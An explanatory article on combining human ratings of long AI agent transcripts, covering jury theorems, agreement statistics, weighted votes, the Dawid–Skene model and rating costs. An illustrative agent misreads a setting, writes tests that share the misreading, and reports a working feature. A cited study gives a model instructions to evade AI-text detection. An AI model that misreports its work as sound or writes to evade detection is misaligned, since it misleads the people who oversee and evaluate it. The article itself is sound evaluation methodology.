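# Aggregating human ratings of long AI outputs: when many cheap raters beat a few careful ones

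## Long model outputs and the people who rate them

Developers of artificial intelligence rely on people to judge how good their systems' outputs are. They use these ratings to publish scores, decide whether to release products and train their systems further. Rating a one-line answer takes seconds, but language models now also write research reports of many pages and work as agents that search the web, run code and edit files for many steps before they finish. Rating this material takes much longer, and raters make mistakes. The standard remedy is to collect several ratings of the same output and combine them, by majority vote or with a statistical model. This is called aggregation. Whether it helps depends on how the raters err, and it always costs money because each additional rater has to read the same material.

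The case for combining many judgments dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet proved in his jury theorem that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority is right more often than one voter alone. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several observers errs when nobody knows the correct answers. Collecting several labels per item became routine in the 2000s, when Amazon's Mechanical Turk let researchers buy small judgments from strangers online and the ESP game got players to label images for fun. In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (2010), Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues worked out when relabeling an old item is worth more than labeling a new one. Their examples were questions a worker can answer at a glance, such as whether an image contains a storefront.

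### What a transcript contains

An agent transcript is the full record of one run: the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a file) and their results. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) define a "trajectory" in nearly the same way in *Counsel*, and other authors use the word "trace".

Suppose a public library asks a coding agent to add late fees to its lending software. At step 6 of 60, the agent opens a settings file, finds the line "grace = 48" and assumes the number is in days. The documentation gives the unit as hours, but the agent never opens it. At step 15, the agent writes the fee calculation with a grace period of 48 days. At step 30, it writes tests based on the same misreading, so they pass. At step 41, it notices that fees have too many decimal places and fixes the rounding. In its last message, the agent reports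 a working feature and twelve passing tests. Everything after step 6 looks competent, so a rater will approve the run if they read only the ending, or if they read all of it but don't question the unit at step 6.

Real runs fail in the same way. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a different part of the budget but not the lodging total. Across the paper's 1,140 failed runs, which averaged 156 steps, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. In 28.4% of the runs, it came more than 100 steps before the end.

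Other collections that Zhang and colleagues list average between 7.5 and 52 steps, though each counts steps in its own way. Length can also be measured in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The 32,370 runs in *Interlock* (2026) had a median of about 74,000 recorded tokens and 40 tool calls, and one run in twenty exceeded 171,000 tokens. The British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs on hacking exercises, many with transcripts as long as a novel. Larger token counts can overstate how much a person would have to read. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test with software tasks that run for hours, median use ranged from 0.4 million to 21.9 million tokens per run across pairings of model and agent software. Most of those tokens were earlier text that the software sent to the model again with every call, which a human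 reader needs to read only once.

### Kinds of rating

The simplest rating is pass or fail. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators compared an agent's finished freelance project with a professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Raters can also score an output on a scale. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators graded each run from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, adherence to instructions and quality of planning. Finally, raters can give a preference between outputs. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work on the same task, some by people and some by models.

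The hardest rating is locating the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest step that introduces an error that matters to the failure and that the agent never repairs. Steps that only carry an existing error forward do not count, so the answer in the library example is step 6, not step 15 or step 30.

The number of possible answers affects how often raters agree by chance and whether a vote produces a majority. Two people who guess pass or fail at random agree half the time, while two who pick one of 156 steps at random agree less than 1% of the time. Three raters always produce a majority on pass or fail, but when asked to name a step, they can each choose a different one, leaving no majority.

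### What counts as correct

A rater's accuracy is the probability that the rater's judgment matches the correct answer, so measuring it requires a source for that answer. Sometimes a program can supply it. τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with a known goal state, and coding benchmarks run tests. These checks also make errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* documents them for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, and the review identified 249 as broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

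A program may also check something narrower than what people care about. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code changes written by AI. Even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests.

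That allowance was necessary because expert opinion, the usual substitute where no program can decide, is also inconsistent. The maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without being told the source, and accepted 68% of them. Working on old problems without the usual automated checks may explain part of the shortfall, but a single expert's verdict is clearly an unreliable reference label. Researchers therefore build a consensus. Zhang and colleagues kept labels on which annotators matched exactly, sent disagreements to two experts, and dropped 60 of 1,200 transcripts because of unresolved ambiguity or inadequate labels. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably leaves an easier set of transcripts than the original.

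A question of preference may have no correct answer. One reader wants a short report and another wants a thorough one, and neither is mistaken. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. When preferences differ, a vote estimates how many people prefer each output. If 60 of 100 readers prefer the short report, the other 40 have not made an error, so someone has to decide whose preferences count before accuracy can be measured.

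### Who rates, and what a rating costs

Crowd workers are people recruited online for small tasks, usually with little training. Trained annotators do this work regularly. The ten in *TRACER* (2026) had about a year's experience each and earned 50 yuan (about $7) an hour. Domain experts come from the profession whose work they judge. Most studies of long transcripts avoid crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues used 22 computer science postgraduates, and Pisupati and colleagues hired three data scientists with more than ten years' experience each.

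For budgeting, it is useful to distinguish cheap raters from careful raters, who cost more per rating but err less often. Job title doesn't determine which kind a rater is. A postgraduate may be a cheap rater when given ten minutes per transcript and a careful one when given two hours.

| Study | What the rater did | Time per rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | accepted or rejected a finished project | 11.4 minutes |
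| Mazeika and colleagues | compared two finished projects | 17.4 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues | checked errors that a model had already flagged | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues | located every error and gave scores | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | compared experts' and models' work | over an hour |

Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 per transcript, or $19 to $25 an hour. Four further rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours of labour, which Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, price at $38 with wages of $20 an hour. They put Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, at $9.20 per transcript. Three experts labelled those runs in 84.3 hours altogether, or 27.5 minutes per transcript. (Ma and colleagues call this the time per annotator, but their own division gives the total.)

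Raters spend most of this time reading, and it is not enough. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of hints for novice programmers, uses 238 words a minute as the average reading speed for non-fiction. At that speed, and by the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, the median *Interlock* transcript would take almost four hours to read. This speed may not apply to code and logs, and raters can skip directory listings without loss, but anyone who rates a transcript of that length in half an hour has left most of it unread.

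Reading time also makes it slower to get a rating from a second rater than to ask the first rater another question. If reading takes 25 minutes and judging takes five, a second question to the same rater takes five minutes, while the same question to a second rater takes thirty. Ipeirotis and colleagues found repeated labels especially useful where a label is cheap compared with the item being labeled, though they could also help in other cases when labels were noisy. For long transcripts, the label often costs more than the transcript.

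Some researchers reduce the work for human raters by having a model draft the annotations. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents with 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps, used Claude Opus 4.6 for this. Two people then reviewed each failed run in full and made the final decision on every label.

### What the ratings are for

The same ratings can serve three purposes, and the effect of an error depends on the purpose. Someone investigating an incident needs a correct verdict on each transcript, because a right verdict on one doesn't make up for a wrong verdict on another.

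Someone who wants to estimate how good a system is, or which of two is better, can tolerate many mistakes in individual ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, which gave nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, so no single comparison mattered much. But averaging does not remove all the error. Suppose raters reject one in ten sound outputs and pass one in ten bad ones. A system with 60% sound outputs will then appear to have 58%, and one with 40% will appear to have 42%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and rating more transcripts will not restore it.

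The third purpose is to train another model, so the ratings' value depends on how well that model performs afterwards. In the experiments of Ipeirotis and colleagues, models learned nothing from labels no better than coin flips, however many there were. Above that level, more accurate labels and more examples both helped, and which helped more depended on how accurate the labels already were and how many examples the model already had.

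### Agreement beyond chance

When nobody has reference labels, researchers usually report how far raters agree with one another. The raw percentage can mislead, since two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, whether or not they have read anything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each rater kept the same label frequencies but applied the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented cases in which two raters each judge 100 transcripts.

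| | Failures common | Failures rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say fail | 45 | 1 |
| Only the first says fail | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says fail | 5 | 5 |
| Both say pass | 45 | 89 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the right-hand column, each rater fails 6% of the transcripts, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. The observed agreement of 0.90 is barely higher. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) shows the same effect in practice. Three experts reviewed 25 agent transcripts, and nearly every label was "correct". The experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067.

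Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts that encountered it, treats the low values as an artefact and prefers another coefficient. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* uses an adjusted kappa that, with two labels, fixes chance agreement at one half, and this would give 0.80 in both columns above. The low kappa is still informative, because the raters agreed on only one of the eleven transcripts that either of them failed in the right-hand column. That is a problem for someone trying to find failures, but not for someone who wants the overall failure rate, which both raters put at 6%. A fixed threshold cannot distinguish between these uses. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, requires a kappa of at least 0.6 before a measure can inform a decision, so it would rule out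 the ratings for both.

High raw agreement also deserves suspicion. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a project, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement on preferences between two agents was only 56.9%, but chance would have produced about 33%, so the lower figure is better evidence that the evaluators were responding to the same qualities.

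Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy. Two raters who both miss the library agent's misreading at step 6 agree perfectly. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both started from the same model's draft, which may account for some of that agreement.

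## Majority voting: how many weak raters equal one strong rater

Agreement statistics don't measure how often a panel of raters is right. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how this depends on panel size in the simplest case. As set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each rater independently has the same probability p > 1/2 of giving the correct one. The majority of an odd-sized panel is then right more often as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 1. People who read the same misleading text tend to make the same mistakes, so real panels usually do worse than the theorem predicts.

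For a panel of n raters, with n odd, the accuracy of the majority is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

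| Raters in the panel | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.837 | 0.942 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.980 |
| 21 | 0.826 | 0.974 | 0.999 |

Nine raters at 0.7 therefore match a single rater at 0.9. At 0.6 it takes 41.

To see why the figures rise, add two raters to a panel of 2k − 1. The newcomers can change the result only if a single vote decided it. If the panel was wrong by one vote, two correct newcomers rescue it, and this happens with probability C(2k − 1, k) pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵏ. If the panel was right by one vote, two mistaken newcomers overturn it, with probability C(2k − 1, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹. The gain minus the loss is

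C(2k − 1, k) × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ × (2p − 1)

The gain from adding two raters is positive whenever p is above one half, but it shrinks as the panel grows because fewer votes are decided by a margin of one. When p is 0.7, going from one rater to three adds 8.4 percentage points, while going from 19 to 21 adds 0.6. Accuracy still approaches 1, because in a very large panel the share of correct votes settles close to p, which is more than half.

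Panels with an even number of raters are poor value under simple majority voting. If ties are broken by a coin flip, four raters are exactly as accurate as three.

### When most raters are wrong

If p is below one half, the expression above is negative, and each added pair of raters makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose 40% of raters would question the unit at step 6 of the library agent's run and the rest would approve it. A panel of three would catch the failure 35% of the time, a panel of nine 27%, and a panel of 21 17%.

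Requiring a majority causes this problem, so lowering the threshold can fix some of it. If the same raters each wrongly fail only 5% of sound runs, failing any run with at least two "fail" votes out of five catches 66% of such errors, compared with 32% under majority voting, and rejects about 2% of sound runs. This works only because these raters miss real errors much more often than they report false ones.

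Raters who are right less than half the time are less of a problem when there are many possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's result to plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. They proved that the correct answer is the most likely winner if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the correct answer wins approaches 1.

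In one of their examples, voters choose the correct option out of five with probability 0.35 and the wrong ones with probabilities of 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The correct option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101. Adding voters helps much less when one wrong answer is nearly as popular as the right one. With three options at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins 41% of the time with 11 voters and 69% with 101, even though each voter is right with probability 0.40 rather than 0.35.

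Voting could help a great deal in finding the decisive error in a long transcript. Suppose each rater names the correct step 30% of the time, and no two mistaken raters ever name the same wrong step. Any step that two raters name must then be the correct one. Five raters find it 47% of the time, and nine find it 80% of the time. On a pass-or-fail question, the majority of nine raters who are each right 30% of the time would be right only 10% of the time, because every mistaken rater would vote for the same wrong answer.

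But wrong answers about transcripts probably cluster. In the library example, the faulty fee calculation at step 15 is an obvious but incorrect choice. If 40% of raters name step 15 and 30% correctly name step 6, a larger panel is more likely than a small one to choose step 15.

### Weighting raters of unequal accuracy

Condorcet's theorem gives every rater the same accuracy. When accuracies differ, an equal vote wastes information. Suppose that, before anyone reads a transcript, failure and success are equally likely. A "fail" vote from a rater with accuracy p makes the odds of failure p to 1 − p, by Bayes's rule. A "pass" vote makes them 1 − p to p. If the raters err independently, their odds multiply, so the logarithms add:

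log-odds of failure = Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over raters who vote fail − Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over raters who vote pass

The most accurate rule is therefore to give each vote the weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy, and choose the side with the larger total. In natural logarithms, a rater with accuracy 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, one at 0.7 has 0.85, one at 0.8 has 1.39 and one at 0.9 has 2.20. A rater at 0.5 has zero weight, and one below 0.5 has a negative weight, so a "pass" from that rater counts as evidence of failure. If "fail" votes are added and "pass" votes subtracted, the sum has to start below zero when failures are rare. With one failure in ten transcripts it starts at −2.20, so a single "fail" from a rater at 0.9 raises the odds of failure only to even.

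A rater with 0.9 accuracy is more likely to be right than two raters with 0.7 accuracy who both disagree with them, but less likely to be right than three. Matching the 0.9 rater's accuracy by majority vote still takes nine 0.7 raters, because three often don't all agree.

A panel with equal votes can be less accurate than its best member. If one rater is right 90% of the time and four others are right 70% of the time, a simple majority of the five is right 89.0% of the time. If the votes are weighted by the log-odds of each rater's accuracy, the four can overrule the best rater only when they are unanimous, and the panel is right 91.7% of the time. Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, call the trade-off between panel size and average competence the quality-versus-quantity dilemma, and give an algorithm for finding the best panel size when extra members lower the average.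 The dilemma arises when an organiser hires the best raters first. *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2005) covers panels drawn at random, where a larger odd panel is right more often if everyone in the pool is more accurate than a coin flip.

How much does the whole panel know under the best weights? Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, measure this with a quantity they call the committee potential:

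Φ = Σ (pᵢ − ½) log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

Each rater adds to the panel's potential, Φ, by an amount that grows with the distance of the rater's accuracy from one half. Berend and Kontorovich proved that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−Φ/2). They also proved a lower limit on the error that falls as Φ rises, so a panel has a small error only if its potential is large. The upper limit is loose for panels of ordinary size. Nine raters with an accuracy of 0.7 have a potential of 1.53, which gives an upper limit of 47%, but their actual error is 10%. The potential is therefore more useful for judging whether a large and varied panel can be reliable than for predicting its error rate.

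These weights require known accuracies. If accuracy is instead estimated from test questions, a rater who answers five out of five correctly would receive an infinite weight. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which avoids this problem but cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding rater. Without any test questions, the accuracies have to be estimated from how the raters agree with each other, which is the problem that Dawid and Skene addressed.

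### An exchange rate between cheap and careful raters

The binomial formula gives the number of cheap raters whose majority is at least as accurate as one careful rater. For large panels there is a simpler rule. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, showed that under the best weights the error falls roughly as e to the power of minus a sum, to which a rater of accuracy p contributes

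−log(2√(p(1 − p)))

When votes are weighted optimally, a panel's error rate falls roughly exponentially as raters are added. A rater with 0.9 accuracy adds 0.511 to the exponent and a rater with 0.7 accuracy adds 0.087, so in a large panel one rater at 0.9 is worth 5.9 raters at 0.7. A simple majority vote reduces error at the same exponential rate only when all the raters are equally accurate.

| Accuracy of each cheap rater | Needed to match one rater at 0.8 | Needed to match one rater at 0.9 | Cheap raters per rater at 0.9 in large panels |
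|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 41 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 |

The bottom row slightly overstates how many raters are needed, since three raters at 0.8 reach 0.896, just short of 0.9. Larger panels of strong raters take fewer weak raters per strong rater to match. Matching a majority of three raters at 0.9 takes 21 raters at 0.7, or seven for each, and matching five takes 33, or 6.6 for each. Few people will pay for 33 readings of one transcript, so the third column is the realistic one for long outputs.

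The number of cheap raters needed to match one strong rater is also very sensitive to the cheap raters' accuracy. A drop from 0.7 to 0.6 multiplies that number by more than four, so someone who assumes 0.7 when the true accuracy is 0.6 will hire less than a quarter of the raters they need.

### How length changes the price

A cheap panel saves money if one careful rating costs more than all the cheap ratings needed to replace it. The output's length affects that comparison because every panel member has to read it.

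Suppose a careful rater earns four times as much per hour as a cheap one. Both take five seconds to read a one-line answer, then the cheap rater decides in ten seconds while the careful rater spends two minutes checking. The careful rating takes 125 seconds instead of 15 and, at four times the wage, costs 33 times as much. Nine cheap ratings therefore cost about a quarter as much as the careful rating they replace. If both raters instead have to read a transcript that takes 25 minutes, and nothing else changes, the careful rating costs only 4.3 times as much as a cheap one, so nine cheap ratings cost about twice as much as the careful rating.

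In general, if reading takes time R and judging takes J, the ratio of costs is

(careful wage / cheap wage) × (R + J for the careful rater) / (R + J for the cheap rater)

As R grows, the second fraction approaches 1 and only the ratio of wages remains. If cheap raters earn $20 an hour and have an accuracy of 0.7, the panel is cheaper than a careful rater with an accuracy of 0.9 only when the careful rater charges more than $180 an hour. If the cheap raters' accuracy is 0.6, that threshold rises to $820 an hour.

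Cheap raters can keep their price down by skimming, but this helps only if they lose little accuracy. If skimming lowers a rater's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.6, the panel has to grow from 9 to 41 raters to stay as accurate. Skimming then saves money only if it takes less than 22% of the time of a full reading, or under five and a half minutes for a rating that normally takes 25. Accuracy may also fall by much more than ten points if the ending gives no sign of the error, as in the library run. How accuracy changes with reading time has to be measured by experiment.

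*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) cites an earlier study in which Mechanical Turk workers spent only seconds reading long texts before rating them. Such ratings cost little however long the text is, but there is no reason to expect them to be better than chance.

### Cheap raters against experts in practice

The best-known evidence for cheap raters comes from very short texts. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected ten labels per item from Mechanical Turk workers on five language tasks that already had expert labels. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had scored the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how closely each expert's scores correlated with the average of the other five, and then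 how many workers' scores they had to average to match an expert.

Across all seven scores, it took four workers on average to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.689 against 0.711 for a single expert. The 7,000 scores cost $2 altogether, so even nine workers would have cost less than one expert.

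Pooled workers also came close to the experts on the other tasks. When ten workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, their majority vote matched the reference label on 89.7% of items, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such items. When workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, their vote differed from the reference label once, and the label turned out to be wrong. Snow and colleagues also tried weighting the votes, using items that experts had labelled to estimate the weights. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events, across panels of two to ten workers.

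These results are weak evidence about long outputs. The longest item was a paragraph, and workers needed only the surrounding words to choose the meaning of "president." The tasks also required no knowledge beyond ordinary English, so the workers' mistakes were largely lapses and differences in judgment, which averaging reduces.

Cheap ratings failed in translation, which is a harder case. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd workers with professional translators as raters of translated news documents. The raters scored whole documents one segment at a time, with the surrounding text in view. The documents contained 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each segment had ten versions, some by human translators and most by machines. Crowd workers gave each version one score from 0 to 6. Six professionals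 per language pair used the same scale, and each version received three of their scores. A separate group of professionals marked and classified individual errors.

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowd did not. Among translations from Chinese, the crowd gave first place to a machine system that the professionals using the same scale had ranked seventh, and seventh place to one of the two human translations. Among translations from English, it ranked one of the three human translations fifth, behind two machine systems. That translation was a deliberate paraphrase with unusual wording and sentence structure. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

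Random error can hardly explain the crowd's result, even though the crowd gave fewer ratings than the professionals. If single scores varied with a standard deviation of one point, the average of 2,000 would have a standard error of about 0.02. For translations from Chinese, the crowd scored the lower-ranked human translation 0.08 below the machine system it rated highest, while the professionals scored it 0.31 above that system. Differences in strictness among the 70 crowd workers could add some noise, but a shared preference for literal wording fits the pattern better. Hiring more crowd workers with the same preference would have made the average scores more precise without correcting the ranking.

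The professionals' judgment also serves as the standard of correctness, which complicates the comparison. But the two groups of professionals had no members in common, used different methods, and produced nearly the same ranking, so the ranking is unlikely to reflect a few individuals' tastes.

Earlier studies favoured crowd ratings of translations, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that those studies used older, weaker translation systems and that their findings may not carry over to better ones. The same concern applies to any kind of AI output. As systems improve, they make fewer obvious errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that most cheap raters miss. Raters who were accurate enough for last year's model can be right less than half the time on the errors of this year's model.

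Russell and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of individual and pooled accuracy, because they knew the correct answers. They asked people whether articles of under 1,000 words were written by a person or by AI. The 300 articles were split into five batches of 60, and half of each batch was AI-written. In the first batch, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their accuracy was therefore 52% or 53%, barely better than chance, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. If their slight edge was real and their errors were independent, a majority vote would need roughly 650 such raters to reach 90% accuracy. At the $2 per article that Russell and colleagues paid each rater, the vote on one article would cost $1,300.

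Five people who often used language models for writing judged all 300 articles. Individually they were right on 95%, 88%, 79%, 96% and 96% of them, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. This is close to the one or two errors that Condorcet's reasoning predicts for independent raters with those accuracies.

The majority vote corrected for the weakest of the five raters, who did well on the first three batches but took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. When the AI articles came from OpenAI's o1-pro, a model that often wrote that way, this rater detected only 17% of them. In the last batch, where the model also had instructions for evading detection, the rater detected none. The other four outvoted this rater because they looked at different things, such as the names of people in the article, the flow of the argument or whether quotations sounded natural. If all five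 had relied on informality, they would have missed nearly every AI article in that batch.

The experienced raters also cost no more, since everyone received the same $2, or about $15 to $30 an hour. Russell and colleagues noticed that one early participant was almost perfect, then recruited four others with a similar background. Choosing better raters helped far more here than a larger panel could have. Such people may be harder to find for other tasks, because the relevant experience is not always as common or as easy to ask about.

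Whether pooling cheap raters worked depended mostly on why they were wrong. Snow's workers could do the task but did it inconsistently, and pooling their answers made up for that. Freitag's crowd workers and Russell's inexperienced raters did not know what to look for, and voting doesn't fix that when few of the voters know. Rating long transcripts takes both steady attention and knowledge of what to look for. If a rater overlooks the line "grace = 48" through inattention, a second or third may well notice it. But a rater may also read the line and never think to check the unit. If most of the panel would do the same, one reader who knows lending software is more useful than any number of additional votes from similar raters.

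## The Dawid–Skene model: estimating each rater's errors

The Dawid–Skene model estimates each rater's accuracy from the ratings alone, whereas weighting votes by log-odds requires someone to know it already. The model also allows a rater's accuracy to differ between failures and sound transcripts, while the simple version of log-odds weighting assumes it is the same for both. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table that shows, for each correct answer, how often the rater gives each possible rating. Dawid and Skene developed the model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patient records, where several clinicians may record the same fact differently.

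### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

On a pass-or-fail question, two numbers determine a rater's confusion matrix. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the rater flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that the rater passes. Suppose 20% of an agent's transcripts are failures, and each rater flags 40% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the sound transcripts. Each rater is then right on 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 86.4% of transcripts, which is only slightly better than the 80% someone would get by passing every transcript unread.

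A majority vote of five raters is right 86.3% of the time, slightly less often than a single rater, who is right 86.4% of the time. The majority would be right 98% of the time if each rater had the same 86.4% chance of being right on every transcript, whatever the correct answer. The majority almost never rejects a sound transcript, but it catches only 32% of failures, compared with 40% for one rater, and larger panels catch even fewer.

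The remedy is to give a flag more weight than a pass, because these raters rarely flag acceptable outputs but often pass failures. By Bayes's rule, a flag multiplies the odds of failure by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, or 0.40/0.02 = 20. A pass multiplies them by the share of failures the rater misses divided by the specificity, or 0.60/0.98 = 0.61. In natural logarithms, a flag has a weight of +3.00 and a pass −0.49, so one flag outweighs six passes.

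Before anyone reads the transcript, the odds of failure are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the raters make independent errors given the correct answer, five ratings change the odds as follows.

| Flags out of five | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 41% |
| 2 | 23 | 96% |
| 3 | 750 | 99.9% |

Rejecting any transcript with at least two flags therefore gives the fewest errors. The next table compares the results of different rules on 1,000 transcripts, 200 of which are failures.

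| Rule | Failures caught | Sound transcripts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80 (40%) | 16 (2%) |
| Majority of five | 63 (32%) | fewer than 1 |
| At least two flags of five | 133 (66%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| Any flag of five | 184 (92%) | 77 (9.6%) |

Whether to act on a single flag depends on how much harm each error does. Moving from two flags to one catches 52 more failures but rejects 74 more sound transcripts, so it is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. The policy that minimizes expected harm rejects a transcript when its odds of failure exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a careful rater checks every flagged transcript, a false alarm means one extra reading. The any-flag rule would send that person 261 of the 1,000 transcripts, and 71% of them would be real failures. If a false alarm instead means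 discarding an expensive run that nobody can repeat, the two-flag rule may be better.

With the right threshold, larger panels become useful again. For these raters, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is about one flag for every seven raters, plus slightly more because failures are rare. A panel of 21 should reject a transcript that gets four or more flags. This rule catches 99% of failures, compared with 17% for a majority vote, and rejects fewer than one in a thousand sound transcripts.

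### Finding the error rates without correct answers

These rules depend on the failure rate and on each rater's sensitivity and specificity, which differ between raters. None of these numbers is known at the start. The Dawid–Skene model can estimate them together by treating the ratings as the outcome of a simple random process. In this process, each transcript has a correct label k with probability πₖ. Rater j then gives label l with probability eⱼ(k, l), an entry in that rater's confusion matrix. Given the correct label, each rater errs independently of the others.

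The probability of all the ratings together, called the likelihood, is

L = Πᵢ Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ eⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the label that rater j gave transcript i. The inner product runs over the raters who read that transcript, the sum over every label that might be correct, and the outer product over all transcripts. The best estimates are the values of π and e that maximize L.

Estimating each rater's error rates is circular, because it depends on the correct labels, and working out the probable labels depends on the error rates. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the labels, uses it to estimate the error rates, then uses those rates to update the labels, and repeats. Dawid and Skene describe it in their abstract as "slow but sure", and no round lowers the likelihood.

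In an example with six transcripts and three raters, A, B and C, the first guess at each transcript's probability of failure is the share of raters who flagged it.

| Transcript | A | B | C | Starting guess | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | flag | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | flag | flag | pass | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
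| 4 | pass | pass | flag | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 6 | flag | pass | flag | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The maximisation step estimates the error rates by counting each transcript partly as a failure and partly as sound. The starting guesses add up to 2.67 failures and 3.33 sound transcripts. Rater A flagged transcripts 1, 2 and 6, which together count as 2.33 failures, so A's sensitivity is 2.33/2.67 = 0.875. They also count as 0.67 sound transcripts, so A's false-alarm rate is 0.67/3.33 = 0.20. The same calculation gives B a sensitivity of 0.625 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and C a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30.

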